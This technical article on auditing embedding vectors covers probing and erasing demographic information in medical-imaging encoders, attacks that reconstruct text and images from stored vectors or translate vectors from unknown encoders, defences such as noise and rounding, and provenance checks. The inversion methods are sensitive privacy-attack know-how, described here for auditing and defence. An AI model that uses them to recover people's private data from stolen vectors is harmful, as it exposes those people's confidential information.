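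*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports on models that predicted age, sex and race from heart ultrasound videos. The models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well, and experiments suggested that these predictions depended on known confounders. Such a model can still predict race better than chance in its original population, but its accuracy falls where the confounders relate to race differently.

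### Information held and information used

Vectors can hold information that the system doesn't use. To test whether the system uses a property, an auditor can erase that property from the vectors and see how the output changes.

Deleting the direction a probe reads can leave the same information elsewhere in the vector. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a vector (*y*, *y*) that holds the same property twice. If the probe reads the first number, deleting that number leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the property from the second. In Jiang's experiments on small language models and related networks, newly fitted probes recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. The auditor should therefore fit a new probe after each deletion.

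*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that removes all linearly readable information about a property at once. It rests on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant answer, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when every group has the same average vector. The method rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the property, and undoes the rescaling. For two groups, this amounts to

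$$r(x)=x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

Here δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. *LEACE* moves each vector parallel to the line joining the two averages, just far enough for the averages to coincide. Among linear methods that achieve this, it changes the vectors least on average.

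The insurer could erase the day–night difference from its stored vectors, scale them back to length 1 and recalculate the customer's similarity score. If the score fell from 0.94 to 0.90, the flag would depend on the erased component. The auditor should repeat the test with random directions, since any deletion changes the scores somewhat. Jiang used this control when deleting whole sets of readable directions from two pretrained models. The models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy, while deleting random sets of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3 per cent. Even with this control, the erased component may include correlated properties such as the type of camera.

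### Do chest X-ray encoders hold race and sex?

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, including on data from other hospitals. Radiologists do not generally think they can do this. The team then tested whether other factors could explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, diagnostic labels gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Among patients with no recorded finding, the image models still had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.95.

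These results show that the images contain information about race, but not whether a network trained for another purpose keeps that information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* by freezing a network and training a new final layer, a linear probe, to predict race. They used 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients in the CheXpert dataset and kept each patient's scans in a single data split. For comparison, they ran the same test on three other networks.

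| Network that produced the vectors | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe worked about as well on a network trained on everyday photographs as on the disease detectors, so a score of 0.78 is not evidence that a network learned to recognise race from training to detect disease. Even random weights preserve some of the information in the image. For sex, the AUC exceeded 0.90 with all three trained networks. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a disease detector uses the property.

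They also found that, among CheXpert scans whose correct label was not "no finding", the detector wrongly gave that label to 23 per cent of Black patients' scans and 20 per cent of White patients'. After the team resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease prevalence, both rates were 20 per cent. The balanced test still showed a difference for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, which the detector found in 72 per cent of Black patients' positive scans and 78 per cent of White patients'.

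Probes on later encoders give similar results. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a linear probe on a frozen chest X-ray model predicted demographics better than radiologists. The probe and three radiologists were compared on the same 480 images, which were balanced by sex, age and race.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also measured how much classifiers use the encoded patient attributes. They tested six encoders on 230,697 images from 60,518 patients, none of which the encoders had been trained on. They subtracted the part of each vector that a patient attribute could linearly predict, then trained new classifiers for ten findings such as pneumonia.

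| Attribute | AUROC of the linear probe | Average loss in finding AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Race was the easiest attribute to read from the vectors, but removing it reduced the classifiers' performance the least. Losses were larger for attributes more strongly associated with the findings, and this association explained about half of the variation in the losses. Because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers after each removal, the small losses for race show that a classifier can be trained to perform nearly as well without the linear information about it. A deployed classifier with fixed weights might still use that information. To test this, an auditor should run the unchanged classifier on vectors from which the information has been removed.

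Across nine encoders, the AUROC differed by an average of 0.069 between the best and worst of four racial groups. In the six encoders used for the removal tests, erasing race reduced this gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues think the gap reflects differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they appear, along with noise in the smaller groups.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports that erasure did narrow an error gap between age groups. The study used *LEACE* to erase sex, race and age together from the embeddings, then trained small nonlinear classifiers on them. With BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and text, the classifier had originally missed disease more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.167 to 0.054. With RAD-DINO, a radiology encoder, the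 gap fell from 0.136 to 0.101. The gap between the sexes was close to zero before and after erasure, although a linear probe could read sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's original embeddings.

Kim and colleagues saw no such improvement across age groups when they removed age together with two heart conditions, possibly because they compared AUROCs, which depend only on how a classifier ranks patients within each group. Askari and Golnari counted errors at a fixed threshold, and erasing age can shift a whole group's scores relative to that threshold without changing the ranking within the group. The studies also used different hospitals and classifiers, and Askari and Golnari's confidence intervals come from only three training runs.

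### What a positive or negative result supports

Kim and colleagues' results support the claim that a linear probe can predict sex and race from these six encoders' vectors for new patients at that hospital. This is enough to treat the vectors as sensitive data. It does not show that any single coordinate represents sex, that the encoder learned to recognise sex during training, or that a diagnosis depends on it. Anyone applying the result to another hospital would first need to test it there.

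A negative result supports a weaker conclusion than a positive one, because it shows only that this kind of probe, trained on this sample, did not recover the property. Askari and Golnari's probes after erasure illustrate the difference.

| Encoder and property | Linear probe, before and after erasure | Nonlinear probe, before and after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893, 0.564 | 0.914, 0.794 |
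| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704, 0.512 | 0.683, 0.591 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998, 0.683 | 0.998, 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802, 0.541 | 0.804, 0.666 |

After erasure, a nonlinear probe on BiomedCLIP still predicts race above chance, though an auditor who ran only the linear probe might conclude that race was gone. For sex in RAD-DINO, erasure made almost no difference to the nonlinear probe's score. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the vectors preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A failed probe is therefore not enough to show that the vector does not hold a property.

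A probe can fail across a whole dataset even when the information is still detectable within subgroups. He et al. used *LEACE* to remove signs of a chest tube from X-ray vectors. In their dataset, chest tubes were strongly associated with a collapsed lung. Across all patients, a probe then did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but among patients with the same diagnosis, it could still detect who had a tube. They also note that a linear probe fitted to the same data as the eraser will score 0.5 by construction, so only a test on new data is informative.

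A small sample also limits what a negative result can show. With 100 day and 100 night photos in the test set, an AUROC of 0.50 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.08, so the probe's true score could be as high as 0.58. The auditor should decide in advance the highest score that would count as negligible and check that the whole interval lies below it. Running the same probe, with the same number of photos, on a property that the vectors are known to hold is also helpful. If the probe fails to detect that property too, its failure to detect night scenes is very weak evidence that the vectors lack that information.

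## Reconstructing the input from the vector

Reconstruction, also called inversion, estimates the whole input from a stored vector. It may reveal details that nobody was looking for, such as a name or a diagnosis, whereas a probe can only test for a property that someone has thought of in advance. Much of the research is about what a thief could learn from a stolen database of vectors. An auditor can use the same results to judge how carefully an organisation should guard its vectors.

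### Vec2text

The best-known method for text is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). It works as a loop. One language model, the inverter, turns the target vector into a rough guess at the text. The program encodes the guess and compares the resulting vector with the target. A second language model, the corrector, then rewrites the guess to bring the two vectors closer together, and the loop repeats. If φ is the encoder, *e* the target vector and $x^{(t)}$ the guess after *t* rounds, the next guess is

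$$x^{(t+1)}=C\big(e,\ \hat e^{(t)},\ e-\hat e^{(t)},\ x^{(t)}\big),\qquad \hat e^{(t)}=\phi(x^{(t)}).$$

The corrector *C* takes as input the target vector, the vector of the current guess, the difference between them, and the words of the guess.

Suppose the insurer also encodes written claims, and one of them reads "Hail cracked the windscreen on Monday". The first guess might be "A storm damaged the car window", whose vector differs slightly from the target. The corrector learned from millions of such differences, each paired with the correct text, so it may replace "window" with "windscreen" in one round and add the day in another.

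In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) repeated the main experiment on GTR-base, an open text encoder, using 32-token passages from the collection Morris and colleagues had used to train the inverter. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Stage | BLEU, original and repeat | Exact matches, original and repeat |
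|---|---|---|
| First guess | 31.9, 31.4 | 0%, 0% |
| 1 correction | 50.7, 49.4 | 0%, 1% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4, 84.6 | 41%, 59% |
| 50 corrections, several candidates per round | 97.3, 98.5 | 92%, 94% |

The loop therefore matters far more than the first guess. The replication reused the original trained weights, so it confirms the measurements but does not test whether a newly trained inverter would do as well.

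### Length, subject matter and training

Reconstruction gets much less accurate as texts get longer. For text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI encoder, Seputis and Langerak recovered 8.1 per cent of passages of about 81 tokens exactly, compared with 8.0 per cent in the original study. In a wider test on the same encoder, BLEU was 95.1 for Quora questions averaging 16 tokens, 58.1 for web passages of 72 tokens, and 9.1 for scientific abstracts of 127 tokens.

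The inverter accounts for part of this effect. Morris and colleagues trained one inverter for ada-002 on texts of up to 32 tokens and another on texts of up to 128, but released only the second. The unreleased inverter had recovered 60.9 per cent of 32-token passages exactly, while the released one recovered 4.8 per cent in the repeat. Both inverters worked on vectors from the same encoder, so a low recovery rate may reflect a poorly matched inverter rather than a lack of information in the vectors.

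In the wider test, the texts' subject and length changed together. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) kept the length at 60 to 80 characters, about a dozen words, and compared five kinds of text with 800 samples each. They trained new inverters and correctors for GTR-base and two commercial encoders. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and extra spaces.

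| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of program code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The health-related instructions are prompts that contain words such as "symptom" or "doctor", so the 47.4 per cent does not apply to medical records. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made these prompts easier to recover. Paraphrasing the general instructions lowered the rate for every encoder, although the paraphrases were meant to preserve the meaning. The drop would make sense if the language models reconstruct familiar wording more easily.

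The table doesn't show which of the three encoders is most private, because each column comes from one training run of one method, with at most five corrections and a single candidate per round. The rate of 9.0 per cent for GTR-base on Wikipedia passages is far below the 92 per cent that Morris and colleagues originally obtained with 50 corrections, several candidates per round and test passages from the training collection. An attacker who used more corrections and candidates might do much better than the rates in the table.

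Passwords are a harder test, because an inverter can rely little on grammar or subject matter to guess them. Seputis and Langerak encoded 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three strengths. They recovered 36 per cent of the easy ones (such as "sandy13"), 22 per cent of the medium ones and 4 per cent of the hard ones from ada-002's vectors. The GTR-base inverter recovered none. A language model without the vector would have almost no chance of guessing the right password, so the successes are good evidence that ada-002's vectors can hold spelling as well as meaning.

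### What the attacker needs

To use vec2text, an attacker needs the stolen vectors, the name of the encoder and a way to submit texts to it. Keeping the encoder's weights secret does not prevent the attack. Elaasar and Lopes trained both vec2text models for text-embedding-3-small in about 62 hours on five graphics cards, using vectors from OpenAI's public API.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares the requirements of several later methods. ZSInvert needs no training, but it has to query the encoder throughout its search. A general-purpose language model proposes texts, and the program keeps those whose vectors are closest to the target. TEIA needs no access to the encoder if the attacker has a small set of leaked texts with their vectors, because it trains a substitute encoder on them. In one test on an OpenAI encoder, TEIA's reconstructions had a cosine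 similarity of 0.48 to the originals, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method.

All the methods in this comparison need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Keeping the encoder's name secret may not prevent such access. Raelijohn and colleagues report that suitable queries can identify the encoder behind a search system from a list of known candidates, using only the documents the system returns.

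### Translating vectors from an unknown encoder

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements. Its method, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of an encoder the attacker can run. It needs a large collection of vectors from each encoder, but the two collections can come from entirely different texts. The attacker can then apply reconstruction methods designed for the known encoder.

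Zhao and Li fitted a rotation between two CLIP models, which suggests why vec2vec might work, although they needed images that both models had encoded. Vec2vec has no shared items, so it relies on how each encoder's vectors are arranged relative to one another. If one encoder places texts about surgery close to texts about nursing and far from texts about football, the other probably does too.

Vec2vec trains networks that carry each vector into a shared space and out again into either encoder's space. Training imposes four requirements:

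- A separate network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
- A vector carried into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space should return almost unchanged.
- So should a vector translated into the other encoder's space and back.
- The similarities between pairs of vectors should survive translation.

Dropping the last requirement reduced the matching accuracy for one pair of encoders from 91 per cent to zero.

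Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million 64-token passages per encoder. For each test text, they checked whether its translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other candidate, usually out of about 8,200. The first three rows of the table cover 14 translations between encoders built on different base models. Encoders that shared the base model BERT could be matched almost perfectly without translation, so they are a weak test of the method.

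| Texts or encoders tested | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| From CLIP's text vectors to other encoders | 0–72% |
| From other encoders to CLIP's text vectors | 0–35% |

The average cosine similarity between translated and correct vectors can be high despite these failures. For medical records translated from GTR to the E5 encoder, the average was 0.82, yet only 1 per cent of the matches were correct, and the correct record ranked about 1,414th on average. A large component shared by all E5 vectors would explain this.

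Accuracy also depends on the number of vectors from the unknown encoder. In one test with a million vectors from the known encoder, 10,000 from the unknown encoder gave 1 per cent correct matches and 50,000 gave 81 per cent. A small database may therefore be safer from this method, provided the attacker cannot find more vectors from the same encoder elsewhere.

To test what can be recovered from the translated vectors, Jha and colleagues used them to pick ten likely conditions for each medical record from a list of 2,673. Across the 14 translations, the ten included at least one correct condition for 9 to 36 per cent of records, compared with 76 to 100 per cent when the encoder was known. They also reconstructed text from 50 emails sent at the energy company Enron. For the best pair of encoders, a language model judged that 80 per cent of the reconstructions revealed information about the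 original email. One email about an expense report awaiting approval came back as "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec...", which has the right subject but no usable date.

These results mean that an organisation cannot rely on an unknown or private encoder to keep its vectors unreadable. But they do not show that an attacker can recover whole documents this way, especially when the documents differ from the translator's training texts.

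### A simpler translation

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the neural networks with a linear map. It first sorts each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters, then pairs the clusters across the two encoders in the way that best preserves the similarities between them. If clusters 3 and 8 are close in one encoder, their partners should be close in the other. To reduce errors, it repeats this 30 times with new clusters. It then uses each vector's similarities to the paired clusters to find a rough match in the other encoder. Finally, it fits a rotation to these matches, then repeatedly finds new nearest neighbours and refits the rotation.

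With about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, this matched 96 to 100 per cent of the test texts correctly in each of the 20 translations. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas Dar estimates that vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card. The final map is an average of several rotations, so it is only approximately a rotation, but its accuracy suggests that these encoders arrange texts in much the same way and differ mainly in their axes.

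A company therefore cannot protect its vectors by applying a secret rotation, because rotation preserves the similarities the matching depends on.

Dar drew both sets of vectors from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia passages, although no text appeared in both. A thief would usually have to guess what kind of texts the stolen vectors came from. The experiments measured only matching, not how much text an attacker could recover after the linear translation. They also do not show whether the translation would work on medical records.

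### Reconstructing images

CLIP reduces an image from 150,528 numbers to a vector of 512. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) reconstructs images from such vectors without training a decoder. The program adjusts an image step by step to move its CLIP vector closer to the target, using the encoder's weights to work out which changes will help.

If the program adjusts the pixels directly, the result usually looks like noise, even though its vector matches the target almost perfectly. Fort and Whitaker get natural-looking pictures by expressing the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single block of colour to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusting all the layers together. They also shift the image at random and add noise at every step, so that a match cannot depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

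In their examples, the reconstructions keep the main objects, colours, lighting, artistic style and overall composition, but fine details differ between attempts. From the vector of the customer's photo, the method might produce a silver car with a damaged door, but any number plate in the picture would probably be made up.

This evidence consists of selected examples with no measured success rate. The experiments also combined three CLIP models, so the program presumably had three vectors for each original picture, while a stolen database would normally hold only one. Fort and Whitaker state that one model is enough and that combining them improves quality only marginally, although some CLIP models worked badly for reasons they could not identify.

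Image encoders can also output one vector per patch, which keeps far more detail. DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, produces 256 patch vectors of 768 numbers each. That makes 196,608 numbers, more than the picture itself contains. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (Calvo-González and Fleuret, 2026) uses a decoder from earlier work that accurately reconstructs pictures from these vectors if the pictures resemble those it was trained on. It may distort the colours of unfamiliar pictures.

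They also compress the patch vectors to as few as 2,048 numbers and find that the decoder still produces good images. But they measure quality by comparing the overall statistics of the reconstructed and original pictures, which does not test whether each reconstruction has the right details. They also do not use DINOv2's summary token, the one vector that represents the whole image. We can therefore learn little from their results about a database like the insurer's, which keeps one vector per photo.

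### Defences and their cost

An organisation should not treat stored vectors as anonymous by default, because some allow exact recovery of the input and many more reveal its subject. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention periods that suit the source text. Likewise, the insurer may still hold information about the customer's car if it deletes her photo but keeps the photo's vector.

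Morris and colleagues proposed making vectors harder to invert by adding a small random number to every coordinate. Seputis and Langerak confirmed that this makes the input harder to recover, and found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave the best balance between privacy and search quality. In a vector of 768 numbers with length 1, that is a little over a quarter of a coordinate's typical size. Too much noise damages search results, so the noise level has to be set separately for each system.

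Noise would also lower the insurer's similarity scores. If the insurer added this amount to its 512-number vectors and scaled them back to length 1, two photos with a similarity of 0.94 would typically score about 0.89, below the threshold of 0.92. The insurer could lower the threshold to compensate, but individual scores would still vary by about 0.01 in either direction, which could change the outcome in close cases.

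Quantisation, which rounds the numbers so that each takes less storage, needs no such adjustment. Seputis and Langerak rounded every coordinate to one of 256 levels and tested five collections of texts. Rounding lowered the reconstructions' BLEU scores from between 35.9 and 63.1 to between 16.0 and 27.3. Search quality fell by no more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rounding the vectors is easy and made the inverter less accurate, but it may be a weak defence because the inverter had learned from unrounded vectors. Unless some coordinates are unusually large, rounding to 256 levels changes the direction of a 768-number vector by less than one degree, so nearly all the information should remain. An attacker who trained an inverter on rounded vectors might recover much of the lost accuracy. An organisation that relies on quantisation or noise should test it against an inverter trained on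 vectors protected in the same way.

### When the decoder fills the gaps

A reconstruction can be fluent and plausible but inaccurate, because a language model can fill gaps with whatever usually appears in such texts. In *ctELM*, for example, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B to describe clinical trials using only the vectors of their published abstracts. A small adapter network converts a vector into a form that can take the place of a word in a prompt. Users can then ask for the abstract, a plain-language summary or a comparison of two trials.

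The abstracts averaged 304 tokens, much longer than the texts vec2text handles well. Ondov and colleagues encoded the generated abstracts again and compared their vectors with those of the originals. The average cosine similarity was 0.87 for their best models and 0.82 for the best version of vec2text, even though vec2text had the advantage of a separate vector for each section.

They then averaged the vectors of two randomly chosen abstracts and had the model generate an abstract from the average, which corresponded to no existing document. Two medical experts, who co-wrote the paper, saw each invented abstract next to a real one and had to say which was real. The experts chose the invented one in 44 per cent of 50 pairs, where 50 per cent would be chance. The abstracts that vec2text generated from the vectors of real documents fooled them in only one of 50 pairs. How convincing a text seems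 is therefore a poor guide to whether it matches a source.

The vector still influences what the model writes. When Ondov and colleagues moved vectors along a direction that separates trials in children from trials in older adults, the ages in the generated abstracts changed accordingly. A reconstruction therefore mixes information from the vector with details the language model adds because they are probable, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone which details come from the vector.

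Exact recovery is stronger evidence, but it can still depend partly on the language model's ability to predict likely wording. If a vector indicates a question about asthma symptoms, the model may predict the rest of the sentence correctly. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they did not separate this ability from the information in the vector. One way to do so is to shuffle the vectors, so that the model reconstructs each text from another text's vector. If the reconstructions still score well on general similarity to the supposed originals, the measure is too lenient. Counting correct names, dates and amounts separately would also help, since these are harder to predict.

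An auditor can encode a reconstruction again to check whether its vector is close to the stored one. A close match does not confirm that the reconstruction was the original input, because different inputs can have nearly equal vectors. Vec2text also searches for texts that match the vector, so a high similarity is partly a result of the search. In the test on passages of about 81 tokens, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.99 to the targets, but only 8.1 per cent were exact. A low similarity does rule out the reconstruction as the original input, provided the auditor uses the same encoder and preprocessing.

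## Establishing which input and which encoder produced a vector

An embedding vector does not contain the file name, the encoder version or the date. If the insurer's software attaches the customer's vector to the wrong claim, all 512 numbers stay the same, so an auditor cannot detect the mistake from the vector alone. To establish input identity (which exact input, after which preprocessing, produced the vector), the auditor needs records from the time of encoding. If the encoder is still available, the auditor can also encode the claimed input again and compare the two vectors.

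### What to record

SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint called a hash. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the insurer stores the hash of each photo on arrival, the customer can later hash her own copy, and a match shows that the insurer received exactly that file, even if the insurer has since deleted it. A mismatch is less informative, because a messaging app that recompresses a photo changes its hash even if the picture looks the same.

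The file hash identifies the photo before it is cropped and resized for the network, so the insurer also needs a hash of the resulting pixel values. For text, the equivalent is a hash of the tokens left after truncation. Two photos that differ only in the strips removed by the crop have different file hashes but identical pixels after preprocessing, so they produce the same vector.

The record should also include the preprocessing settings, because nobody can reconstruct them from a hash. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, list resizing, cropping and normalisation among the steps that engineers should save, along with the software environment and execution logs. Some processing happens after the network produces the vector. Elaasar and Lopes, for example, normalised the vectors from Mistral's service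 in their own software, so a record of the call alone would have missed this step.

The record also needs the exact encoder version, the time of the call and a link to the stored vector. *The Technical Debt of Earth Embedding Products*, a post by engineers who work with satellite embeddings, recommends publishing a hash of the source imagery, the model version and the date of encoding. The engineers spent three days finding out why AlphaEarth's vectors loaded upside down. In such cases the vectors are correct, but software assigns them to the wrong land.

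### How names failed in a radiology benchmark

*Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) examines an archived pilot study of models that write reports on chest X-rays. The pilot was meant to compare two prompts, A and B, on 30 X-ray studies with five families of models, but the program used a third prompt, C, for all 60 calls to Claude models. The file names and results tables still listed A and B. Kozłowski inferred the use of C from the code, because the archive did not include the requests.

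Four X-rays used a format in which the lowest pixel value means white instead of black. The software did not invert them, so the models received negative images. The source files were intact, so checking their names or hashes would not have revealed the error. In five cases, the software that extracted findings from the written reports received only the first 4,000 characters. The archive also lacked the providers' exact model identifiers, and the published files contained outdated model names.

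Kozłowski withdrew the benchmark's claims about model performance and prompts, and set out rules for future audits.

| To establish | Not sufficient | Better evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The name of the test condition | The text in the request | Make no claim about the prompt's effect |
| The image | The file name | The file's header data, the preprocessing code and the final pixels | Exclude the image if its view or polarity is unknown |
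| The model | A nickname, or an alias that the provider can redirect | The requested name and the exact identifier the provider returned, with the time and address of the call | Limit any claims about a specific model |

The same rules work for encoders. The prompt rule, for instance, applies to the fixed instruction that some search encoders add before a query. Kozłowski also distinguishes a missing record from a contradictory one. If the insurer did not log the encoder version, an auditor cannot confirm which version ran, but the missing record is not evidence that the wrong version ran.

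### How much repeated calls vary

In a re-encoding check, the auditor encodes the claimed input again, with the recorded settings and encoder version, and compares the result with the stored vector. The comparison needs a tolerance based on how much repeated calls vary, because rounding differences can make even the right input produce different numbers.

An encoder's vectors for the same input may not vary at all if the hardware and software are fixed. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Tallent and colleagues, 2025) tested three open text encoders in eight configurations each, and five runs of the same configuration always produced identical vectors. Switching from 32-bit numbers to the 16-bit format FP16 moved the vectors by a distance of 0.0006, and switching to BF16, which stores fewer digits, moved them by 0.0063. For vectors of length 1, these distances correspond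 to cosine similarities of 0.9999998 and 0.99998.

Hardware can also affect the vector. *Valori* (2025) describes bit-level differences between the results from a Windows PC and a MacBook running the same encoder and code. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that language models' outputs varied with the type and number of graphics cards and with the number of inputs processed together. A commercial service might change any of these between two calls.

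For commercial encoders, the available measurements come from individual users. In *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user encoded the same texts repeatedly with text-embedding-3-small. Most pairs of vectors were identical or had a similarity of 0.9999994. But for one short title, about a quarter of the attempts gave a similarity of only 0.968.

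Another participant posted a language model's analysis, which attributed the problem to the user's assumption that the vectors had length 1. The user's figures support that assumption. The reported distance of 0.2518 and dot product of 0.9683 fit the formula for vectors of length 1, since 2 − 2 × 0.9683 ≈ 0.2518². The user also normalised the vectors explicitly and got nearly the same result. The participant who posted the analysis had measured the similarity of one question and one paragraph 100 times, and the results ranged only from 0.824468 to 0.824574.

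In *Non-deterministic embedding models?*, another user encoded two words 10 to 15 times with the same encoder and got a different vector in two cases. A reply in *Why `OpenAI Embedding` return different vectors for the same text input?* reports differences between OpenAI's service and Microsoft's Azure service for the same model, a good reason to log the address of the call. We can't tell from these reports how common large differences are or whether they still occur.

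If a vector of length 1 moves by a distance *d* between repeats, its similarity to any other vector of length 1 changes by at most *d*. A similarity of 0.9999994 between repeats corresponds to a distance of about 0.001, which is too small to bring a score of 0.94 below the insurer's threshold of 0.92. A similarity of 0.968 corresponds to a distance of about 0.25, which is large enough to do so.

### Checking the insurer's flagged photo

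The numbers in this example are invented. The auditor first hashes the photo in the claim file, and the hash matches the one logged on arrival. The auditor then applies the logged crop and resize settings, and the hash of the resulting pixels also matches.

To set the tolerance, the auditor encodes 200 other archived photos 20 times each, on several days, and compares the results with their stored vectors. The lowest similarity is 0.99995. The auditor also compares pairs of photos of the same car taken seconds apart, and the highest similarity is 0.991. A tolerance of 0.9999 accepts every repeat and rejects all of these near-copies.

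The customer's photo has a similarity of 0.99998 to its stored vector, so it passes. The earlier photo passes too. The newly computed vectors have a similarity of 0.94 to each other, the same as the original score, so a one-off error in the encoding does not explain the flag.

If the customer's photo had scored only 0.97 against its stored vector, the cause could be a wrong photo, different preprocessing or a changed encoder. The auditor could encode other photos from the same day. If they also score about 0.97, the preprocessing or the encoder has probably changed. If only the customer's photo scores that low, the insurer may have linked the vector to the wrong file. The auditor should still encode her photo several more times, in case its vector varies unusually between runs, as the title's did in the forum thread.

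### Why a match is not conclusive

A match is strong evidence because few photos are likely to fall within such a narrow tolerance by accident. But a resaved copy of the photo or the next frame in a burst might also match. The hash can distinguish these files.

One can also deliberately construct an input to match a vector. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adjusted a grey image to bring its CLIP vector as close as possible to that of a target photo. With standard CLIP, the result looked like noise and the target was unrecognisable, but the same procedure produced recognisable pictures with a version trained to resist small manipulations. These are selected examples, but they agree with Fort and Whitaker's experience of adjusting pixels directly.

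Someone with access to an encoder's weights can change an image's vector considerably while barely changing the image. Croce and colleagues also tested encoders on choosing which of two images was more similar to a reference image. A standard CLIP model agreed with people 85.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered each pixel value of the reference by at most 4 levels out of 255, agreement fell to zero. For the more resistant version, it fell from 91.1 to 71.8 per cent. In the insurer's case, this would be a serious concern only if someone had both the access and a motive.

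Many images must share exactly the same vector, because there are far more possible images than possible vectors. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 8 bits per value, takes about 1.2 million bits, while a vector of 512 numbers at 32 bits each takes 16,384. Almost all of the images that share a vector would be meaningless noise, however, so we cannot infer from this how often real photos do.

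### Does every text have its own vector?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) argues that many language models are essentially injective, meaning that different inputs produce different internal states. The theorem covers the internal state at the last token in decoder-only models, which process text from left to right.

The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two different texts as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The proof constructs weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same final state, and the proof also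 shows that gradient descent does not move the weights onto the set where this happens.

They also compared the final states of 100,000 texts in each of six models, about 5 billion pairs per model. No pair was closer than their collision threshold of 0.000001. In a harder test, they took the ten texts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and found no collision among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

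The theorem does not cover several steps between the text and the stored embedding vector, so a perfect match does not guarantee that the text has been identified. Preprocessing can make two texts identical before they reach the network, for instance by lowercasing them or cutting off the end. Pooling can give different sets of token vectors the same average, and normalisation discards differences in vector length. This does not show that real texts end up with the same vector because of these steps. Nikolaou and colleagues leave image encoders to future work.

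The proof also assumes exact numbers, whereas computers round them. Suppose an encoder accepts 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and a database stores the 768 coordinates of each output vector at 8 bits each. There are about 2^7,660 possible texts but at most 2^6,144 possible vectors, so some texts must share a vector, even if most of those texts are gibberish. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the models' weights to 4 or 8 bits, but rounding the weights is different from rounding the output vectors.

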